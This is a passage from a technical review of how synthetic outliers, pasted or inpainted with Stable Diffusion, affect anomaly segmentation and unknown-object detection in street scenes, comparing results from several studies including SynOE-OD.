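| Anomaly track | RbA | 91.1% | 89.4% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

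On Lost & Found, inpainting raised AP by 8 to 11 points in all three methods. These gains are well above the spread Tian and colleagues saw between training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. With its lower FPR95, RbA wrongly flags about 56,000 pixels per frame instead of 148,000. On the anomaly track, inpainting lowered AP in all three methods, by 10 points for RPL. Cityscapes mIoU differed by less than 0.1 points between pasting and inpainting.

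Loiseau and colleagues trained only RbA, with two sizes of its Swin backbone. They compared training on pasted COCO objects with training on all 23,040 of their inpainted images and on the 656 hand-picked ones.

| Training outliers | AP, Swin-B | FPR95, Swin-B | AP, Swin-L | FPR95, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 11.8% | 79.6% | 15.0% |
| Pasted COCO objects | 85.3% | 8.5% | 88.7% | 8.2% |
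| Inpainted, hand-picked | 84.9% | 8.1% | 88.0% | 7.9% |
| Inpainted, all | 84.8% | 8.2% | 88.6% | 8.3% |

All three kinds of outlier gave nearly the same result. Loiseau and colleagues suspect that training needs little realism, which would also explain why simple pasting works so well.

Loiseau's group names RoadAnomaly21, the image set of the anomaly track, as its test set. But its results for RbA without outliers, an AP of 78.4% and an FPR95 of 11.8%, match those de Jorge's group reported on the older Road Anomaly set. On the anomaly track, de Jorge's group measured 86.9% and 86.4%. Loiseau's table may therefore show results on Road Anomaly.

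The two studies agree where they overlap. In de Jorge's experiments, inpainting lowered RbA's AP by 0.5 points on Road Anomaly and 1.7 points on the anomaly track. In Loiseau's, it lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.5 points when all images were used. De Jorge's large gains were on Lost & Found, for which Loiseau's group reports no training results.

### Why Lost & Found might benefit more

De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how closely the test scenes resemble Cityscapes. Lost & Found looks most like it, while the anomaly track's web photographs look very different, which could limit the benefit of more realistic training images. That would explain the lack of a gain on the anomaly track, but not a loss of 10 points. It also doesn't fit RPL's 5-point gain on Road Anomaly, which also consists of web photographs.

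Their inpainted test sets, which place the same objects in increasingly unfamiliar scenes, provide another check. The table shows how many points of AP were gained by training with inpainted outliers instead of pasted ones.

| Test scenes | Mask2Anomaly | RPL | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | +0.8 | +5.9 | +2.9 |
| IDD (India) | +3.5 | +11.3 | +3.8 |
| ACDC (fog, night, rain, snow) | −0.8 | +15.7 | +29.2 |

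For RPL and RbA, the gains from inpainting grow down the table as the scenes become less familiar, so unfamiliar scenes don't seem to cancel its benefit. Inpainted test objects favour inpainted training, but all three sets use them. Part of the growth comes from the starting values, because AP with pasting was already 88% to 94% in the Cityscapes scenes, which left little room for improvement.

Object size is another possible explanation, since the hazards in Lost & Found are small and the objects on the anomaly track are mostly large. But the obstacle track also has small objects, and the results there are mixed. AP was already above 94% with pasting, so a large gain was impossible, but RPL still lost 2 points with inpainting. Loiseau's large boxes produce objects about the size of those on the anomaly track, yet on large objects they gave no advantage over pasting. Neither study varied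 object size on its own.

Placement may matter more than inpainting. De Jorge's pipeline puts nearly all its objects on the road, where the Lost & Found hazards are, whereas pasted objects usually go in random positions. Lis and colleagues had already raised F1 substantially by changing only the size and position of pasted objects. Pasting COCO objects only onto the road, at the same sizes as the inpainted ones, would show how much of the gain on Lost & Found comes from inpainting.

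Greater object variety is a less likely reason. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* reports 46,751 COCO objects for RPL's usual training, yet RPL gained the most on Lost & Found. The inpainted set probably did offer Mask2Anomaly more variety, since it has 8,925 images and Mask2Anomaly's usual pasting takes objects from only 300 COCO images.

The result depends on the detection method. RPL had the largest gain and the largest loss, while RbA's AP changed by less than 2 points on every real test set except Lost & Found. Loiseau's finding of no difference therefore comes from the method that is least sensitive to the choice between pasting and inpainting. RPL's loss may also depend on very few images, because the anomaly track has only ten public validation images.

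### COCO classes or street objects

De Jorge's group also trained each method on inpainted objects from its list of 25 street objects. Thirteen are inanimate, such as suitcases, wheelie bins and dumped mattresses, and twelve are animals, including a llama and a crocodile. The next table shows how AP changed, in points, when this list replaced the COCO names.

| Test set | Mask2Anomaly | RPL | RbA |
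|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | −4.1 | +5.1 | −2.1 |
| Obstacle track | −0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Road Anomaly | +4.3 | +5.3 | +1.1 |
| Anomaly track | +1.7 | +10.2 | +1.1 |
| Inpainted, Cityscapes scenes | +1.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Inpainted, IDD scenes | −1.3 | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Inpainted, ACDC scenes | +2.4 | +4.5 | −2.8 |

On Lost & Found, the street list of 25 inpainted types also beat pasted COCO objects in all three methods, by 4 to 16 points. The pasted objects covered many more types, so the number of classes can't explain why inpainting did better there. It probably doesn't explain Loiseau's result either, since that group inpainted 42 types.

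The street list gave a higher AP for every method on Road Anomaly and the anomaly track, which both contain animals. Animals make up almost half of the street list and ten of COCO's 80 classes, so the networks trained on the street list probably saw far more of them. The higher AP did not always mean fewer false alarms. Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 on Road Anomaly was 36.7% with the street list, 24.6% with inpainted COCO classes and 18.5% with pasting.

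With the street list, RPL's AP on the anomaly track was 78.2%, almost the same as with pasting. Its 10-point loss therefore isn't a general effect of inpainting, although its FPR95 was still worse (26.9% against 18.1% with pasting).

De Jorge and colleagues describe the methods as somewhat robust to the choice of objects, which is fair for RbA, where changing the object list changed AP by less than 3 points on every test set. But for RPL, the choice of list can matter as much as the choice between pasting and inpainting.

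### Inpainted known classes

The inpainted test sets also contain cars, people and other known classes. If the training images had also contained these classes, correctly labeled, that might explain part of the gain over pasting.

De Jorge and colleagues mention inpainted known classes only for the test sets and for a separate experiment on learning new classes. They describe the anomaly training sets only by listing their unknown objects. The gains on Lost & Found therefore seem to have come without inpainted known objects in training, with every inpainted object labelled unknown, as in ordinary pasting.

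The group says that it used COCO classes absent from Cityscapes, but later gives their number as 80, the size of the full COCO list, which includes cars and people. If training had marked inpainted cars as unknown, the networks trained on the COCO list should have done worse on the inpainted test sets than those trained on the street list. In the Cityscapes scenes, their scores were within about one point of each other. The group probably gave the usual count for COCO instead of the number of classes it used.

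The separate experiment, in which three networks learned six animal classes from synthetic animals, shows how well networks can learn classes from inpainted objects. De Jorge's group measured mIoU on the animals in the Pascal VOC photographs and on the known classes. Each cell gives the animal mIoU, then the known-class mIoU, in per cent.

| Training images | DeepLabv3+ | ConvNeXt | Segmenter |
|---|---|---|---|
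| Real Pascal VOC photographs | 80.6 / 85.8 | 94.4 / 93.9 | 94.8 / 91.4 |
| Cityscapes with pasted crops of generated animals | 26.2 / 25.1 | 61.1 / 67.6 | 76.0 / 75.4 |
| Cityscapes with inpainted animals | 30.4 / 35.8 | 65.5 / 70.9 | 92.4 / 79.1 |
| Cityscapes with inpainted animals and known classes | 28.1 / 53.6 | 69.8 / 82.4 | 93.1 / 89.6 |

Adding inpainted known classes raised mIoU on real cars, people and other known classes by 10 to 18 points. Segmenter came within 2 points of the version trained on Pascal photographs. The effect on the animals ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4.

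For the animals, this comparison of pasting and inpainting is cleaner in one respect than the one with COCO, because Stable Diffusion generated both the pasted and the inpainted animals. Inpainting did better in all three networks, by 4 points in two and 16 in Segmenter. But some of the pasted pictures were poor, such as a collage of small dogs when the prompt was for one dog, so the surroundings may not account for the whole difference.

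Results varied far more between networks than between sets of training images. Trained on the same inpainted animals, DeepLabv3+ reached an mIoU of 30% on real animals and Segmenter reached 92%. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that a network that generalises well learns useful features from synthetic images, while a weaker one overfits to brittle patterns in them. RPL is built on a version of DeepLabv3+, which might be one reason its results vary so much with the training images.

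### High scores on inpainted test images

Training on inpainted objects nearly doubled RbA's AP on the inpainted ACDC scenes, from 32.0% to 61.1%. It slightly lowered RbA's AP on the web photographs of Road Anomaly and the anomaly track.

Inpainted training and test images share more than the presence of unknown objects. The same generator drew the objects, the same segmenter outlined them, and the same blur softened their edges. Nearly all of the objects are on the road, and the street list uses the same object names as the test sets. Any of these similarities can raise a network's score. For example, if the segmenter tends to include a strip of shadow in its masks, a network trained on those masks will learn to flag the shadow, and the test will count that as correct.

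Still, the test sets measure more than these similarities, because networks trained on pasted objects, without any inpainted ones, also scored highly in the Cityscapes scenes. Inpainted test images are most useful for comparing networks that did not train on images from the same generator.

Loiseau and colleagues made that kind of comparison with their 40 Cityscapes-trained networks. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the networks' results on inpainted objects and their results on real objects from the anomaly track. The correlation is 1 when plotting one set of results against the other gives points exactly on a rising straight line.

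| Measure | Correlation, hand-picked images | Correlation, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on the unknown objects | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Detection measures, including AP and FPR95 | About 0.8 | Somewhat lower |

A correlation of 0.8 means a straight line fitted to the synthetic scores accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the real ones. That is enough to identify weak networks, but not to choose between two good ones with similar scores.

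Hand-picking helped in testing but had made no difference in training, possibly because of errors in the labels. If a mask wrongly marks a patch of street as unknown, a good detector loses points for correctly treating it as street, which can change the ranking. In training, correct labels on many other images can outweigh the same error.

Loiseau's group published its test images, and *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) lists 656 inpainted scenes with 26 types of object, alongside real photographs from SegmentMeIfYouCan. If these are the same 656 images, hand-picking removed 16 of the original 42 types, so the hand-picked training set had fewer types of object as well as fewer images.

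These correlations may not hold for small hazards, because Loiseau and colleagues chose the anomaly track for having objects about as large as their inpainted ones. Also, none of the 40 networks had trained on outliers, and training on inpainted outliers can raise a synthetic score without raising the real one. When RPL was trained on inpainted instead of pasted COCO classes, its AP rose by 6 points on the inpainted Cityscapes scenes but fell by 10 on the anomaly track.

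Better generators and more plausible placement seem to make synthetic tests more accurate. In *ClimaOoD*, Liu and colleagues correlated entropy on their generated images with entropy on the anomaly track. The correlation was 0.72 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.86 with version 2 and 0.88 with the larger SDXL. Removing the rule that scales objects with distance lowered the version 2 correlation to 0.77.

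### Comparisons from 2025

The method in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* pastes generated objects into street images. Stable Diffusion generates each object in a separate image, from a prompt such as "One dog in the wild", and a second model cuts the object out. A third model, the harmonisation blender, finds a position in the street image and adjusts the object's size and lighting. The blender also processes ordinary COCO objects. This blending is meant to stop the detector from learning the unnatural look of pasted objects.

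To test this, the researchers trained RPL once on 44,500 COCO objects pasted in the usual way and once on the same number of harmonised objects, of which 25,051 were generated and 19,449 came from COCO. They tested both versions on two of the usual test sets and on ComsAmy, their own collection of 468 web photographs, almost half of them taken in bad weather.

| Test set | AP, pasted | AP, harmonised mix | FPR95, pasted | FPR95, harmonised mix |
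|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 66.7% | 71.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Road Anomaly | 67.7% | 67.7% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| ComsAmy | 59.4% | 63.9% | 50.7% | 43.0% |

Results improved on Lost & Found and hardly changed on Road Anomaly, much as in de Jorge's experiments with Mask2Anomaly and RbA. The gain on ComsAmy is further evidence that more realistic outliers can still help in unfamiliar scenes. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the generated objects from that of the blending, so better blending of COCO objects might have been enough to produce the gains.

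Using more objects also helped. With the full method, which includes a new loss and a new score, going from 11,125 to 44,500 objects raised AP from 72.9% to 77.9% on Lost & Found and from 65.7% to 74.2% on Road Anomaly. Loiseau's group saw no such benefit from using 35 times as many images, but they trained RbA, whose outlier training adjusts only a tiny part of the network.

Liu and colleagues used their *ClimaOoD* images to train four methods, including UNO, which adds an explicit class for outliers. Each cell gives the AP in per cent, first with the original training data and then with *ClimaOoD*.

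| Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Road Anomaly | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 78.3 / 81.3 | 88.6 / 90.5 | 89.4 / 91.3 | 98.4 / 98.0 |
| RPL | 70.6 / 75.9 | 71.6 / 78.9 | 88.5 / 91.1 | 96.7 / 97.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 69.5 / 74.2 | 80.1 / 83.7 | 95.5 / 95.0 | 92.8 / 95.3 |
| UNO | 74.5 / 80.1 | 87.2 / 89.8 | 90.3 / 92.0 | 80.1 / 84.4 |

AP rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and this time it rose on the web photographs too. It isn't clear what the original training data were. For one experiment, Liu and colleagues describe them as a mixture of pasted and text-to-image data, equal in size to their own set. But RPL's original results on Lost & Found and Road Anomaly are almost identical to those that *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* lists for RPL with its usual COCO training. If Liu and colleagues took these results from earlier work, the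 comparison is with pasting, but the two versions may differ in more than their training images.

Varied scenes account for part of the gain. When Liu's group used only the clear-weather city scenes from its own data, RbA's AP on the anomaly track rose from 89.4% to 90.2%, and RPL's rose from 88.5% to 89.8%. With the full set, RbA reached 91.3% and RPL 91.1%. More than half of RbA's improvement and half of RPL's thus came with the other weather and scenery.

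Pasting remains in use, however. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, published in 2026, follows Mask2Anomaly's recipe and trains on outliers made from COCO.

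## Can synthetic outliers teach an object detector to report unknown objects?

The results so far come from segmentation, where every pixel gets an anomaly score. An object detector instead returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class and a confidence, and treats everything else as background. If it draws no box around a sofa on the road, the sofa gets no anomaly score, and the vehicle has no sign that the detector missed it.

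Synthetic outliers can teach an object detector to report unknown objects. The best evidence comes from SynOE-OD, a 2026 method that trains the whole detector on these outliers. Earlier methods either didn't change how the detector searches for objects or didn't measure whether the search had improved.

### Objects without a box

Object detectors fail to report unknown objects partly because of ordinary training. Annotators draw boxes only around known classes, so an unlabelled object counts as background and the loss penalises any box the detector predicts on it.

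*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leaves nothing to score. It tested Faster R-CNN, a common detector, trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. The detector drew no box in 59% of the images in one set of photographs chosen to show unknown objects, and in 45% of the images in another.

The usual metrics exclude these images. In object detection, FPR95 is defined in the opposite direction from segmentation. The threshold is set so that 95% of the boxes on known objects are accepted as known, and FPR95 is the share of boxes from the unknown-object images that are also accepted as known. Suppose a detector is shown 100 sofas, draws boxes around ten and rejects all ten as unknown. Its FPR95 is a perfect 0%, although it missed 90 sofas.

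Montoya and colleagues also found people and dining tables, both known classes, in photographs that were supposed to contain none. After they removed such images, detectors trained on BDD100K found about 3% to 9% of the labelled unknown objects, depending on the type of anomaly score.

### Scoring the boxes a detector already draws

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates virtual outliers, which are lists of numbers rather than images. They resemble the features that the detector computes for each box just before choosing a class. *VOS* fits a Gaussian distribution to these features for each known class, draws samples from it and keeps only the improbable ones. If cars had a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a virtual outlier might have the value 13.5, which is close to the cars' values but higher than almost all of them.

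A small network φ then turns the free energy E of a box into the probability that the object is known:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

The loss is −log p for known objects and −log(1 − p) for virtual outliers. With BDD100K as the known data and COCO as the unknown, FPR95 fell from 60.1% for plain free energy to 44.3%, and accuracy on known classes stayed the same. Virtual outliers have no edges, colours or decoder traces, so they avoid insertion artifacts. But they only train the detector to score boxes, not to find objects. Montoya's group found that the ordinary Faster R-CNN drew no box in 59% of the images, and the VOS version still drew none in 54%.

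*Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents SyncOOD, which uses inpainted outliers instead. SyncOOD prompts GPT-4 for objects that resemble a known class, such as a mannequin or scarecrow for a person. Stable Diffusion paints the new object over the known one, and SAM corrects the bounding box. A small classifier then learns to separate the features of original objects from those of inpainted ones. Its training data excludes inpainted objects whose features are almost identical to the original's, which often means the edit failed, and those whose features are too different to be useful.

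On BDD100K and COCO, SyncOOD reached an FPR95 of 22.7%, about half that of VOS. With Pascal VOC as the known data, inpainting objects into scenes worked better than generating pictures of single objects, with an FPR95 of 36.4% compared with 52.0%.

These scores may overstate how well the classifier recognises unknown objects. In the test, the known objects come from driving footage and the unknown ones from everyday photographs, so a classifier could do well by telling the two datasets apart. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, make a similar objection to an earlier experiment, which they say tests for foreign data instead of foreign objects. SyncOOD also leaves the detector unchanged, so it can't recover an object that the detector didn't draw a box around.

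*Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) does train the search for objects. Its detector, Faster R-CNN, has a region proposal network, which suggests where objects might be, and later parts that choose a class and adjust the box. Dream-Box trains the region proposal network to treat inpainted outliers, such as transparent or melting versions of known objects, as objects. The later parts don't train on the outliers, to protect accuracy on known classes. A small network scores the free energy, as in VOS.

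With Pascal VOC and COCO, Dream-Box had an FPR95 of 59.4%, slightly worse than the 56.9% of free energy without outliers, while VOS had 47.5%. However, FPR95 doesn't measure whether the region proposal network found more unknown objects, which was the point of training it. If it did, the extra boxes might even have raised FPR95, because they would contain objects the detector used to miss. Isaac-Medina and Breckon didn't report how many unknown objects the detector found.

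| Method | Synthetic outliers | What they train | Can it add boxes on missed objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | Points in feature space | The score, and the features behind it | Hardly |
| SyncOOD | Inpainted over known objects | A separate classifier | No |
| Dream-Box | Inpainted over known objects | The region proposals and the score | Possibly, but not measured |
| SynOE-OD | Inpainted over known objects and on free road | The whole detector, with an extra class | Yes |

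### An extra class for unknown objects

Isaac-Medina and Breckon decided against simply adding an "unknown" class, because real unknown objects might look quite different from the generated ones. SynOE-OD does exactly that. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, describe the following steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene. Its list has 90 entries, of which 62 are animals and the rest mostly household items and road debris.
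2. Pick a known object to replace, or a box on a free stretch of road.
3. Cut out that region with some of its surroundings, paint in an object from the list with Stable Diffusion, and paste the result back.
4. Check the new object and correct its label.
5. Fine-tune a detector on the altered images, with one additional class for all unknown objects.

An outlier that replaces a car takes roughly the car's position and size, so the detector can't use either to identify it as an outlier. The main training set has 10,702 street images from the NuImages dataset, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 inpainted ones. Inpainting removed about 13,100 known objects, so at least 2,500 outliers were painted on free road.

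Step 4 uses Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names. It makes three repairs.

The bounding box usually needs correcting after inpainting, because a penguin painted over a car rarely fills the car's box. If it fills half the width and half the height, the old box and the correct one overlap by only 25%. Grounding DINO draws a new box around the penguin. Without this correction, average precision on small road obstacles was 1.3% instead of 46.9%. Removing box correction from SyncOOD worsened its FPR95 by only about 3 points, probably because SyncOOD doesn't have to learn to locate objects.

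**Restoring known objects.** Sometimes Stable Diffusion paints another car instead of the prompted object. To catch this, Ilyas and colleagues prompt Grounding DINO with both names, such as "penguin" and "car". If it labels the result "car", they restore the original pixels and keep the label "car". This happened to 1,307 of 9,952 replaced cars. Without this step, average precision on cars was 51.0% instead of 54.7%.

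**Removing empty boxes.** If Grounding DINO finds nothing, the group deletes the box.

Missing labels also harm detection. In one experiment, the group left 2,741 inpainted objects in the images unlabeled. Average precision on large anomalies fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for one detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% for another. Removing the same objects from the images lowered average precision by less than a point, so the damage came from training the detectors to treat visible objects as background.

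### How much the outliers help

OoDIS, the benchmark from Nekrasov's group, makes it possible to count missed objects. It adds a separate mask and box for every unknown object in three real test sets, Fishyscapes Lost & Found and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks (RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21). On the anomaly track, 262 connected regions became 739 objects, partly because some images show flocks of sheep.

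AP here scores boxes instead of pixels. It is the average over ten thresholds, from 50% to 95%, for a predicted box's intersection over union with the true box. A high pixel AP doesn't guarantee a high box AP. Mask2Anomaly had a pixel AP of 94.8% on the obstacle track's validation images but has a box AP of only 1.3% on the track's test images.

Ilyas and colleagues varied the share of altered images while keeping the total number of images fixed. They used DINO-DETR, a detector that works without text prompts. The second column shows mean AP over the known classes on NuImages.

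| Share of outlier images kept | Mean AP, known classes | AP, obstacle track | AP, anomaly track | AP, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.4% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 46.4% | 26.1% | 29.9% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 48.2% | 26.2% | 30.4% |
| 70% | 39.2% | 48.1% | 25.5% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.2% |

Training with a quarter of the outliers gives more than 90% of the gain on every test set and lowers the score on known classes by only 0.4 points, compared with about 2 points for the full set. The 0% row is a generous baseline because any box counts as "unknown" there, even if the detector labelled the object "car".

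The number of objects found shows where the gain comes from. Each cell gives the share of unknown objects found, followed by the number of false boxes.

| Detector | Obstacle track | Anomaly track | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5% / 144 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 28.7% / 3,932 |
| VOS | 2.9% / 17 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 17.3% / 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 85.2% / 471 | 57.3% / 1,222 | 64.6% / 2,565 |

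On small hazards, SynOE-OD finds two to three times as many objects as the detector trained only on known classes. On the anomaly track, it finds slightly fewer objects but produces less than a fifth as many false boxes. Training on outliers seems to help the detector locate small objects and separate large unknown objects from known ones, but about half of SynOE-OD's boxes on the obstacle track are still false.

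The comparison with VOS is harder to interpret because Du and colleagues built VOS on Faster R-CNN, an older detector, which may explain some of the gap. But the two had similar accuracy on known classes, so VOS wasn't simply a weak detector.

Most of the drop in AP on known classes was in rare classes whose objects were replaced with outliers. AP fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, but by less than a point for pedestrians and buses, which the group never replaced. Painting more outliers on empty road might therefore reduce the drop.

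### Comparison with detectors that take text prompts

A detector that can look for anything by name might not need synthetic outliers. Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024), in *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, tested this by giving Grounding DINO general prompts such as "foreground objects" and combining the results of two prompts. This zero-shot baseline was the strongest earlier method on OoDIS. The SynOE-OD detectors evaluated on OoDIS were trained on altered images from both NuImages and Cityscapes.

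| Method | AP, obstacle track | AP, anomaly track | AP, Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, prompts only | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR, smaller backbone | 48.8% | 26.9% | 35.3% |
| SynOE-OD, DINO-DETR, larger backbone | 57.6% | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| SynOE-OD, Grounding DINO | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

The best results come from two different detectors, and the smallest detector barely beats the baseline on the obstacle track. If anything, the prompts favoured the baseline, because the 2024 study chose them separately for each dataset, including "animals" for the anomaly track, whereas SynOE-OD uses one fixed class for all unknown objects.

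SynOE-OD depends partly on an open-vocabulary model, Grounding DINO, which corrected its training labels. The researchers also compared training settings on the obstacle track, the anomaly track and Lost and Found, so the results may slightly overstate performance.

### Objects missing from the training list

Twenty of the 90 names on ChatGPT's list also occur in the test sets. Eleven are animals, and nine are road debris such as tyres and cardboard. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 and trained again. As a control, they removed 20 names that don't occur in the test sets, such as printer and vacuum cleaner. The table gives the change in AP in points.

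| Detector and test set | 20 test objects removed | 20 unrelated objects removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR, obstacle track | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| DINO-DETR, anomaly track | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| DINO-DETR, Lost and Found | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Grounding DINO, anomaly track | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Grounding DINO, Lost and Found | −3.6 | −4.1 |

For Grounding DINO, removing unrelated objects lowered performance at least as much as removing the test objects, so the drop probably comes from having fewer or less varied outliers. For DINO-DETR, overlap with the test objects seems to help a little on the obstacle track, where results varied by only about 0.1 points between training runs. On Lost and Found, the difference is within the usual variation.

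The detectors therefore don't need a synthetic example of every object they will have to detect. This directly answers Isaac-Medina and Breckon's worry about an extra class, but it doesn't show that the detectors can find objects that were absent from all their training. DINO-DETR started from weights trained on COCO, which includes sheep, dogs and many household objects, and Grounding DINO had been trained on far larger collections. The shortened list also still contained 51 animals. A stricter test would remove all animals from the list and start from weights trained without them.

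### Restored cars and the shortcut

Restoring the original pixels of regenerated cars keeps the labels correct, but it also removes inserted known objects, which outlier training usually lacks. Every generated object that still has a label is then unknown, so a detector could still use traces of the generator to recognise the extra class.

The group could have kept the generated cars and labelled them "car", since Grounding DINO had already identified them. Regenerated known objects made up about 11% of all inpainting attempts. At that rate, a detector that recognised only that an object had been inserted could not get its loss below about 0.35, by the formula used earlier for pasted known objects.

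The results without this repair are some evidence that the detector does not recognise unknown objects only by traces of the generator. In that version, 1,307 generated cars had the label "unknown", and AP on real cars was 3.7 points lower. If the detector had relied only on those traces, these labels should not have lowered AP on real cars, which have no such traces. Part of the difference may come from the real cars, because restoring them added about 4% more labelled examples.

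The empty inpaintings may also help. The group says it deleted their boxes but doesn't mention restoring the original pixels. If the redrawn patches stayed in the images, the detector learned from them that background can also contain traces of the generator.

Real unknown objects in the training images may teach the detector to ignore such objects. NuImages labels traffic cones and barriers, but Ilyas and colleagues left these out of the known classes because the anomaly track treats them as unknown. They report putting only inpainted objects in the extra class, so real cones and barriers apparently count as background. This is worse than in segmentation, where training usually skips real unknown objects. Here, training would reward the detector for flagging unfamiliar objects only when they are inpainted.

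The effect of longer training fits this concern. Between the first and fourth rounds, mean AP on known classes rose from about 34% to 41% in one run, while average AP on Lost and Found fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. The detector may have adapted to peculiarities of the inpainted objects or learned more firmly to treat anything else without a label as background.

The discarded cars could help separate these explanations. Ilyas and colleagues could run the trained detector on the 1,307 images before restoration and count how often it labels the generated car "unknown", then do the same with the original car in the same place. If the detector labels only the generated cars "unknown", it is responding to the insertion.
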